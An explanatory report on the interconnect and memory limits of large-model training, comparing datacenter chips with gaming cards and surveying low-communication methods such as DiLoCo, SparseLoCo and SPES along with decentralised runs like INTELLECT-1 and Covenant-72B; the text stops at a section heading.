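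Large training runs combine several methods. The traffic from each method grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of these divisions. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. They usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, run the pipeline between servers, and use data parallelism for the rest.

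All the chips also have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip stops the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

### One layer on eight chips

Tensor parallelism depends most on fast links, so it is a useful test of PCI Express (PCIe), the ordinary expansion slot. Suppose eight chips share the feed-forward part of a layer, which consists of two matrix multiplications. The batch has 4,096 tokens, each token has 8,192 numbers, and the matrices widen this to 32,768 numbers and then narrow it again. The work comes to

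4 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 32,768 ≈ 4.4 trillion operations

or 0.55 trillion per chip. Afterwards, each chip holds a partial sum for all 4,096 × 8,192 results, which take up 67 MB at 16 bits. In the ring all-reduce, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 67 MB, or 117 MB.

The table compares the times at full rated speed. The makers' advertised speeds for NVLink and PCIe add both directions together, so the one-way speeds are half as high. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 450 GB/s each way for the H100's NVLink and 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, for its cluster network.

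| Chips and connection | One-way speed (GB/s) | Arithmetic (ms) | Transfer (ms) | Link bytes per 1,000 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 450 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| H100, PCIe | 64 | 0.56 | 1.83 | 0.06 |
| H100, cluster network | 50 | 0.56 | 2.35 | 0.05 |
| RTX 5090, PCIe | 64 | 2.62 | 1.83 | 0.31 |
| RTX 5090, half-width PCIe | 32 | 2.62 | 3.67 | 0.15 |

PCIe is too slow for the H100, which would spend more than three times as long on the transfer as on the arithmetic. The RTX 5090 computes more slowly, so it needs less link bandwidth. Its PCIe slot provides only about a third less bandwidth per operation than the H100's NVLink.

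Newer datacenter chips have narrowed the difference further. Sul and colleagues report that from NVIDIA's A100 (2020) to its B200 (2024), arithmetic speed rose 7.2-fold but NVLink bandwidth only threefold. The B200 has about 0.40 bytes of NVLink bandwidth per 1,000 FLOP, so the gaming card's ratio is only about a quarter lower.

The ratio of transfer time to arithmetic time also shows how many chips can share a layer. For n chips with arithmetic speed C, one-way link speed W and a wider matrix dimension F, it is

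(n − 1) × C ÷ (F × W)

The number of tokens cancels out, so a bigger batch doesn't help. With F at 32,768, computation and communication take equal time for about 16 H100s on NVLink, 11 RTX 5090s on full-speed PCIe, and fewer than three H100s on the cluster network. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic and the same amount of traffic, so communication limits it less. Still, the formula explains why developers rarely use tensor parallelism between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues divided a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers in 2019, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

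### Why gaming cards do worse in practice

The RTX 5090's result assumes that eight cards can use their slots at full speed simultaneously, which an ordinary computer does not allow. Graphics cards share PCIe with network cards and storage drives, according to a textbook chapter published by Manning. A typical desktop processor has 20 to 24 fast PCIe lanes, and one graphics card uses 16. Two cards usually get eight lanes each, which halves the speed of each card's connection. Eight cards with 16 lanes each need 128 lanes and therefore a server processor.

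The cards also cannot normally send data straight to each other, because NVIDIA's standard driver does not let GeForce gaming cards read one another's memory over PCIe. The data goes through the computer's main memory instead. A desktop with two channels of ordinary DDR5 has about 90 GB/s of main-memory bandwidth. Each byte is written to main memory and then read back, so all the cards together can exchange at most about 45 GB/s. Servers have more memory channels but can have the same problem. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that keeping 160 PCIe lanes busy would take about 1 TB/s of main-memory bandwidth, which they call a significant challenge for conventional memory.

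In an H100 server, a switch called NVSwitch connects all eight chips, so any chip can reach any other at full speed. The switch can also do the additions for an all-reduce. Each chip then sends its data once and receives the total once, which cuts the traffic in the example from 117 MB to 67 MB. NVLink doesn't reach its rated speed either. On B200 chips, Sul and colleagues measured 60% to 81% of the rated 900 GB/s each way, depending on how the program moved the data.

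NVLink also has a shorter delay than PCIe, typically about 100 nanoseconds compared with 1 microsecond, according to *Scaling Across Hardware*. The difference hardly affects a transfer that takes a millisecond, but it matters for the small, frequent messages sent during text generation.

The biggest difference is in the network connections between computers. An H100 server has a 400-gigabit connection for each chip, while a gaming computer might have one 10-gigabit Ethernet port for all its cards. With eight cards, that is 320 times less bandwidth per card, or about 68 times less per operation.

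This limits how many copies of a model can train together. In data parallelism, each copy needs enough tokens to keep computing while it sends its gradients. With 16-bit gradients, the minimum is about two-thirds of C ÷ W, where W is now each chip's network speed. This is 13,000 tokens per copy for H100s and 890,000 for gaming cards when eight share a port. A batch of four million tokens, the size developers used for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, would support about 300 copies on H100s but only four on the gaming cards.

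The 9,700 gaming cards from the earlier example would therefore have to split each copy of the model more than 2,000 ways. With 80 layers, that means about 30 cards per layer, well above the 11 that can share a layer efficiently even with full-speed PCIe. A larger batch would ease the problem if the model could still learn efficiently from it.

Some of these obstacles are engineering limits. Fast links take up space at the edge of a chip and use power, and fast networks are expensive. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of a two-layer network for 16,384 chips at about $4,390 per chip, more than twice the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999. The network cards would also need their own PCIe lanes.

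Others are NVIDIA's product choices. Its RTX 3090 gaming card of 2020 had an NVLink connector, which the company dropped from the next generation. The block on direct transfers is partly in software, since the start-up tiny corp enabled them on the RTX 4090 in 2024 with a modified driver. NVIDIA could reverse both choices fairly easily, but that would improve communication only inside the computer and wouldn't supply a cluster network.

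### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

To comply with US export rules, NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of these chips. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so it provides a useful natural experiment on the effect of slower links.

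In the eight-chip example, an H800 would need 0.59 milliseconds for the transfer and 0.56 for the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek got about 160 of the rated 200 GB/s each way, which raises the transfer time to 0.73 milliseconds. They therefore did not use tensor parallelism for training.

DeepSeek relied on pipeline and expert parallelism for DeepSeek-V3. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so most of the parameters can stay on other chips until a token uses them. A schedule called DualPipe lets the chips compute for one group of tokens while they exchange data for another. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

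DeepSeek also changed the model's design to reduce traffic over the slow cluster network. Each token goes to 8 of 256 specialised experts in a layer. If these experts were in eight different servers, the token would need eight transfers over that network. DeepSeek grouped the experts by server and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A chip sends the token once to each of these servers, for at most four transfers, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips within the server.

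These changes had drawbacks. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a GPU as a set of compute cores, called SMs, attached to fast memory. DeepSeek used up to 20 of each chip's 132 SMs to manage communication, leaving about 15% fewer for the model. The chips also sat idle in the pipeline for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step. The limit on experts restricted what the model could learn to do, although the researchers tested changes like this on smaller models first. They also tried a more compact number format for the traffic, but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% to the communication time.

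Zhao and colleagues report utilisation of 39% or 44%, depending on how they count the arithmetic in attention. Meta reported a similar 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B on H100s with full-speed links, but the comparison favours DeepSeek. Both sets of figures are relative to peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. DeepSeek also never trained the same model on H100s, so nobody has measured how much the slower links slowed training overall.

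The H800 has only 0.20 bytes of NVLink bandwidth per 1,000 FLOP, less than the RTX 5090's slot has on paper. DeepSeek's success with the H800 therefore suggests that a large model does not need very fast links inside the server. It does not show that training can do without a fast cluster network, because DeepSeek's servers had a 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection for every chip, as fast as the one SemiAnalysis lists for the H100, and the whole design relied on these connections.

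Slow links limit a model like this more when it generates text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user over 400-gigabit InfiniBand. With NVLink connecting 72 chips at 900 GB/s each way, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and leave out many other delays. Later stages of training also involve generating text, so faster links can speed those up too.

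### How far training can scale

Even the best datacenter links may eventually limit training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that data movement would start to make training runs on H100s inefficient at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They assumed that a run could last at most three months and counted it as inefficient if utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

Under a scaling rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, doubling a model's parameters also doubles its training tokens, which quadruples the total work. Finishing in the same three months then takes four times as many chips. But if the batch stays about the same size, the work per step only doubles, so each chip does half as much in each step.

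Splitting a matrix multiplication into smaller shares increases the communication each chip needs per operation, just as using smaller matrices increases memory traffic per operation. Halving every dimension of a chip's share cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. As the shares shrink, the chips eventually spend more time moving data than computing.

Faster arithmetic can therefore lower the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found a slightly higher limit for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its links were faster relative to its arithmetic. In their simulations, connecting any number of H100s at NVLink speed raised the limit to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Also cutting all delays tenfold raised it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

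They also found a hard limit, which they call a latency wall, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips can make up for low bandwidth, though inefficiently, but they cannot shorten the delay of each message. Epoch AI explains the calculation in a simplified form. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with B tokens per batch it needs 20N ÷ B steps. Each of its L layers has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds of communication in the backward pass. If each takes at least a time t, a step takes at least 4 × L × t. For a run of length T, this gives

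N ≤ (T × B) ÷ (80 × L × t)

With three months of training, four million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits were far off in 2024, when the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the lower limit in about three years if training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would use about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, about a twentieth of that limit. Cost may become a constraint sooner, because a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation.

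Since the estimate, NVIDIA has begun selling racks in which NVLink connects 72 chips, compared with eight in the H100 servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled. This is closer to their case in which NVLink connects every chip, so it should raise the limit. But arithmetic speed has continued to grow faster than link speed, which lowers the limit.

Larger batch sizes have probably raised the limit more. DeepSeek-V3's reported speed and step time imply about 63 million tokens per step, almost 16 times the four million in the estimate. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the limit rises with the square of the batch size, so a batch this large would raise the limit about 250-fold for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The formula also divides by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3. That leaves a gain of roughly 14-fold,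 or a limit near 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure is rough because the formula is for models that send each token to one expert per layer, while DeepSeek-V3 uses nine, which increases traffic.

Bigger batches would help gaming cards as well. With 63 million tokens per step, the cards sharing an Ethernet port could support about 70 copies of a model instead of four. Each copy would then span only about 140 of the 9,700 cards, or fewer than two per layer. It is uncertain whether a 70-billion-parameter model could use such a large batch efficiently, since the useful batch size depends on the model and how far its training has progressed.

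The estimate also assumes that all the chips stay synchronised at every step. Low-communication training does not require this, so it could raise both limits. Producing answers for later training stages also needs less synchronisation, because separate groups of chips can generate different answers without exchanging data with each other for every layer.

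## Training methods that need less communication

In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of a model shares its gradients at every step, which is impractical over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. The gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters total 256 gigabits at 32 bits each, so sending them once at that speed takes 71 minutes. A ring all-reduce would send nearly twice as much data.

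Epoch AI calculates that one exchange, upload and download included, would take about 8 days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3's training run had about 235,000 steps, so at one exchange per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training reduces this time by exchanging data less often, sending fewer bits each time, or both.

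### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each copy of the model train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, repeats the following round:

1. All k participants start with the same weights, θ. Each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each participant trains for H steps in the usual way and ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
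3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the starting weights: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The participants average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
5. They treat the average as a gradient and use it to update the starting weights. This "outer" update has momentum, m, a running total that carries over from earlier rounds:

m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9m)

Only the averaging requires communication. The constants 0.9 and 0.7 are the ones Douillard and colleagues found reliable.

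Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. In the first round, m is also 0.08, so the update is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106. The new weight is 0.894, which is further from 1.00 than either participant moved it. Without momentum, and with 1 in place of 0.7, the new weight would be the average of the two participants' weights, 0.92. The researchers found that plain averaging performed poorly.

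With eight participants and 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Perplexity rose slowly as exchanges became rarer, and was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

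DiLoCo used data less efficiently than a single copy of the model trained for eight times as many steps, which reached a perplexity of 14.72 but took eight times as long. The largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters.

If the 8-billion-parameter model trains for 500 local steps between uploads, its 71-minute upload averages 8.5 seconds per step. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 32 cuts the upload to 8.9 minutes, or 1.1 seconds per step. Together, the two changes reduce traffic 4,000-fold.

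An 8.9-minute upload matters less the longer the participants compute between exchanges. Five RTX 5090s have enough memory for this model and could process about 8,700 tokens per second at 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for cards without fast links. At 131,000 tokens per step, 500 steps would take about two hours, so the upload would leave the cards idle about 7% of the time. The same 4,000-fold reduction would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year.

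### Exchanging data while training continues

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak, because participants still send the data for the whole model at once and wait for the exchange to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Participants keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later.

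With 25 fragments, the participants in the 8-billion-parameter example would exchange one fragment every 20 steps. At 4 bits per value, each upload would take 21 seconds. A local step on the five gaming cards takes about 15 seconds, so the upload would finish within two steps and the cards would not have to wait for it.

The disadvantage is that each merged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that the streaming method's developers recommend a delay of at most five steps. It also describes a test of a five-step delay without dividing the model into fragments. Training became unstable and failed after roughly 500 steps with one group of settings and 900 with another, which suggests that the fragments matter for stability as well as bandwidth.

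In Streaming DiLoCo, every participant still has to wait for the slowest one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. Groups of chips called learners train at their own pace and send fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser can continue once a minimum number of learners have sent theirs, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

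The synchroniser also waits briefly for late learners if there is time to spare. Google tested this on eight learners that used two generations of its TPU chips and ran at different speeds:

| Rule for the synchroniser | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue after one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
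| Continue after one, with a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The system is mainly meant to cope with hardware failures. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds on average. Eight decoupled learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a form of data parallelism that can continue without the failed chips.

The bandwidth savings are also large. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that simulated training across eight datacenters required 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. That is still 14 times the speed of the home connection in the example, and each learner is a large block of datacenter chips.

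### Sending fewer bits

Quantisation means rounding each value so that it takes fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test of simple rounding on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, which ruined the model.

Sparsification goes further by sending only some of the values, usually the largest. Discarding the rest would lose many small changes that matter in total, so participants commonly use error feedback, in which each one keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round's values. Small changes to a weight in the same direction eventually add up to a total large enough to send.

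SparseLoCo combines local steps, sparsification, quantisation and error feedback. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe its three calculations. If eᵢ is the error participant i has saved from earlier rounds, it computes

total = 0.95eᵢ + Δᵢ

message = round(largest values of the total)

new eᵢ = total − message

The participants then average the messages and subtract the result from the shared weights. The method uses no outer momentum, but the saved errors have a similar effect because they also carry over from round to round.

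With the settings Lidin and colleagues used, each participant divides its values into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes 12, so positions make up most of the message. The total is 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits.

The table applies these methods to the 8-billion-parameter model and the 60-megabit connection.

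| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Time for one upload | Upload time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 32 | 71 minutes | 71 minutes |
| DiLoCo | 500 | 32 | 71 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit values | 500 | 4 | 8.9 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| SparseLoCo | 30 | 0.22 | 29 seconds | 1.0 second |

SparseLoCo uses about as much upload time per step as 4-bit DiLoCo but exchanges data almost 17 times as often, so the copies have less time to drift apart. However, each participant has to download everyone else's message, so the download grows with the number of participants while the upload stays the same. With 20 participants, each downloads 33 gigabits per round in this example, which takes about 67 seconds at 500 megabits per second.

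### Quality falls as the number of replicas grows

Adding replicas (full copies of the model) speeds up training, but each additional one contributes less. In Douillard and colleagues' original tests, going from 8 to 64 replicas used eight times as much data and computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Part of the reason is that the replicas' updates partly cancel out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that updates from separate replicas are almost at right angles to each other. The average of M such updates is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so it is a quarter as long with 16 replicas and would be a hundredth as long with 10,000. Google averages the lengths and directions separately, which restores the length but does not bring the replicas' directions closer together. With 16 replicas, doing this for most of the model raised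 the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how results change as training gets larger, to DiLoCo. The laws predict that DiLoCo often does better than ordinary data parallelism with the same number of tokens. But DiLoCo's results in the paper get worse with more replicas. Epoch AI estimates from the paper's tables that eight replicas need about 1.5 times as much training compute as one to reach the same quality. The two findings are compatible because even a single replica can benefit from DiLoCo's outer update.

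Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 replicas by assuming that the penalty grows by half with every eightfold increase in replicas. The penalty would then be 2.25 times at 64 replicas, 3.4 times at 512 and about six times at 10,000. Those 10,000 replicas would achieve about as much as 1,700 equally fast ones without the penalty. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the replica counts in any of these experiments.

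Google's newer results are more favourable. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on benchmarks for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The penalty may also be smaller in long training runs. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text after 26 billion tokens, compared with 55.1 for data parallelism, and 64.9 compared with 64.5 after 1.3 trillion tokens. But a 1.5-fold difference in compute might not show up in average benchmark scores, which are noisy, and Google still saw slightly worse results with 16 learners.

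More communication can also reduce the penalty. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which each replica sends a small selection of its weights to a changing group of others, using simulations of up to 128 replicas of a 134-million-parameter model. Going from 8 replicas to 128 raised the loss by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% when each replica sent all its weights to two others.

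This result depended on each replica contacting half of the others after every step. Each message contained about 3% of the weights, so the number of values a replica sent per step was an eighth of the model's size with 8 replicas and twice its size with 128. With 128 replicas, SPICE sent as many values as the method it outperformed, plus their positions. It used the bandwidth better, but it would not help 128 homes with slow connections.

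### Every replica still needs enough memory for the whole model

DiLoCo and its variants reduce the network requirements between replicas, but they still assume that each participant or group can hold a full model, as Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues point out in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026).

At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB before activations, the entire memory of four RTX 5090s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 10.7 TB, which would fill 134 H100s or 336 RTX 5090s for each replica. The earlier estimate of about a year of transfers therefore assumes that every participant has a small datacenter connected through home internet. The chips within each replica also need fast links to one another.

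Low-communication methods need extra memory. A DiLoCo participant has to keep the starting weights until the end of the round, and a SparseLoCo participant has to store its errors. This data can stay in the computer's ordinary memory for most of the round instead of taking up space on the AI chips. Lidin and colleagues swap the errors and the optimiser's data in and out this way, but they still expected each participant to have at least eight B200 datacenter chips.

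### Splitting the model across the internet

In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the model's layers, so no participant needs a full replica. An RTX 5090 could hold one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, which takes about 14 GB with its gradients and optimiser data. At 40% utilisation, the card could process about 16,000 tokens per second through that layer.

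Sending each token's 8,192 numbers forward and as many gradients back would require an upload speed of 4.2 gigabits per second. A 60-megabit-per-second connection would keep the card busy only 1.4% of the time, but compressing the traffic 100-fold would lower the required speed to 42 megabits per second, which the connection could handle.

Activations are harder to compress than the gradients exchanged between replicas. A participant can make up for a missing part of a weight update in a later round, but errors in activations pass directly into the next layer and, as Ramasinghe and colleagues explain, accumulate from layer to layer. Standard compression methods therefore often damage the model at high compression rates.

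Subspace networks avoid the problem by restricting what passes between stages to a small subspace, which makes the activations easy to compress. Each list of 8,192 numbers is a combination of a much smaller number of fixed patterns. If there are 82 patterns and both computers know them, the sender only needs to transmit 82 coefficients for the receiver to reconstruct the full list. This gives the 100-fold compression without discarding anything the model uses, but it limits what the model can represent between layers. Developers have to build in the restriction from the start, so it is difficult to apply to an existing model.

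Avraham and colleagues combine subspace networks with a form of data parallelism in their system Agora. They divide a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages. The whole model needs 138 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser data, so each stage would need about 20 GB if the stages were equal. Several participants hold each stage, and software sends every batch through whichever participants are available, so a computer can leave without stopping the run. Participants with the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their weights in the background.

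Large batches can hide internet delays. In the 80-stage example, a group of tokens crosses 158 connections on its way through the model and back, which takes about 8 seconds at 50 milliseconds per connection. Keeping all the cards busy would require more than 120,000 tokens in the pipeline at once, a small part of a batch of several million. Wider models are also easier to split this way. Epoch AI notes that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation, so the cards have more time for each transfer.

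For fine-tuning an existing model, Ramasinghe and colleagues use a simpler form of compression, randomly leaving out 95% of the activations. Both computers generate the same random pattern, so they don't need to send the positions of the remaining values. A separate, slower pipeline occasionally runs with all the activations, and its gradients help filter out the noise. At about 200 megabits per second, this made training up to 9 times as fast, and more than 40 times as fast with compressed exchanges between replicas. The method relies on the weights changing slowly, and the researchers' analysis predicts no benefit when training from scratch.

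### Giving each participant its own experts

SPES, a method for training mixture-of-experts models, divides the experts among participants (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*). Each participant trains the shared parts of the model and a few experts, leaving the other experts unchanged. At the end of each round, the participants average the shared parts and copy each expert from whoever trained it.

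If S is the size of the shared parts, E the size of all the experts and Eᵢ the size of a participant's own experts, SPES reduces the memory for weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages from

4S + 4E

to

4S + E + 3Eᵢ

For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 experts and 16 participants, memory use per participant, including activations, fell from 55 GB to 35 GB, and total communication fell by a third.

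The E in the second formula is a serious limitation, because each participant still stores all the weights in case its tokens need any of the experts. By this formula, memory for weights, gradients and optimiser data cannot fall below a quarter of the original amount, however many people take part. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take up 1.34 TB at 16 bits each, which would fill the memory of 42 RTX 5090s. SPES therefore lets a moderately large model fit on a somewhat smaller card, whereas pipeline stages can keep shrinking as more participants join.

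Splitting the experts also wastes some training data, because a token sent to an unchanged expert does not improve that expert. Zhang and colleagues compensate by partly merging similar experts early in training. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, merging raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 49.0 to 51.0. Ordinary centralised training scored 50.0 and DiLoCo 49.8.

These results do not show that SPES works over home internet. The researchers connected the computers for the 2-billion-parameter model with 17-gigabit Ethernet, more than 280 times as fast as the 60-megabit connection.

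### Reinforcement learning with distant text generators

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its own answers, is easier to distribute. Many computers generate answers while a smaller central group scores those answers and updates the weights, so the computers generating answers only have to send text and receive new weights.

An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB at 4 bytes per token, which a home connection can upload in a few milliseconds. But the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which takes 36 minutes to download at 60 megabits per second, or about 4 minutes at 500.

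Asynchronous reinforcement learning hides this delay by letting the generators keep producing answers with an older version of the model while the new weights arrive. According to Epoch AI, the generators are often two to five updates behind. The central group must then run the answers through the current model before training on them, which adds some computation.

Generators don't store gradients or optimiser data, so the 16 GB of weights in this example would fit on one RTX 5090 with room for the key-value cache.

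Generation can account for most of the work at this stage. It uses a chip's arithmetic units inefficiently, and developers may discard many of the answers, such as when every answer to a problem gets the same score and the model can learn nothing from comparing them. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the generators used four times as much compute as the computers that updated the model, but the latter still needed enough memory to train the whole model.

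## Large training runs made outside a single datacenter

Several groups have used low-communication methods to train sizeable language models on computers in different places. Some runs used datacenter chips without the cluster network, while others also lacked HBM and NVLink.

| Run | Model and training data | Chips at one time | Connection between participants | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
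| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s, in groups of eight | Internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to about 160 B200s, in groups of eight | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | About 105 gaming and workstation cards | Internet | 3.1 × 10²² |
| SPES-2B (2026) | 2.1 billion (0.8 billion active), 500 billion tokens | 16 L40S cards | 17-gigabit Ethernet | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
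| SPES-7B (2026) | 7.3 billion (1.6 billion active), 500 billion tokens | 32 A800s, in groups of eight | 13-gigabit Ethernet | 4.8 × 10²¹ |

The computation figures for Covenant-72B and the SPES models assume six operations per active parameter per token.

### Datacenter servers joined over the internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s. Only approved participants could join the run. The servers used DiLoCo to exchange 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Lidin and colleagues report that the chips computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then waited 8.3 minutes for the exchange, so they were computing 82% of the time.

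Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation and let anyone with a server containing at least eight B200 datacenter chips take part. Each peer split a full replica of the model, about 1.15 TB, across the HBM of the chips in its server. The run therefore did without a datacenter network between servers but still used datacenter memory and chip-to-chip links within each one.

At most 20 peers contributed to each update, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The peers trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent an average of 70 seconds on each exchange, which Lidin and colleagues describe as 94.5% compute utilisation. They also report that each peer's connection ran at no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

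Those speeds are too slow for the peers to exchange their messages in 70 seconds. With SparseLoCo's compression, each peer sends about 15.8 gigabits per round, which takes 143 seconds at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the messages of 19 other peers at 500 megabits per second takes another 10 minutes. At these speeds, the chips would compute only 60 to 70% of the time. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast. Either way, the peers had very little bandwidth by datacenter standards, since even 500 megabytes per second is 1/800 of the network bandwidth of an eight-chip H100 server.

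The 94.5% is also a share of time, not of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The published batch size implies that each peer processed about 9,800 tokens per second during the 20 minutes. For eight B200s, that is about 24% of the rated 16-bit speed, below the roughly 40% that Meta reported for Llama 3 405B.

Unlike a datacenter, a run with open participation may receive useless or harmful updates from its participants. A program called Gauntlet checked whether a sample of the updates each reduced the model's loss on a small amount of text. It also compared each update's improvement on text assigned to the participant who sent it with its improvement on other text, to catch participants who copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared ledger like those used by cryptocurrencies. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step, so the run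 could replace one that dropped out.

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to compare the finished model with others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Where it was trained | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
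| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Datacenter | 8 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Datacenter | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Datacenter | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than a datacenter model with slightly more training. The checkpoint of Nous Research's Consilience model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B did much better than both and was roughly as good as datacenter models of its size, though one of those, Meta's Llama 2, had been released almost three years earlier.

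The models in this comparison learned from different data, so it does not measure how much the slow links reduced quality. Covenant-72B finished its training on a mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code, and this stage improved its results on harder tests. A controlled comparison would require training the same model on the same data in one datacenter.

### Gaming and workstation cards

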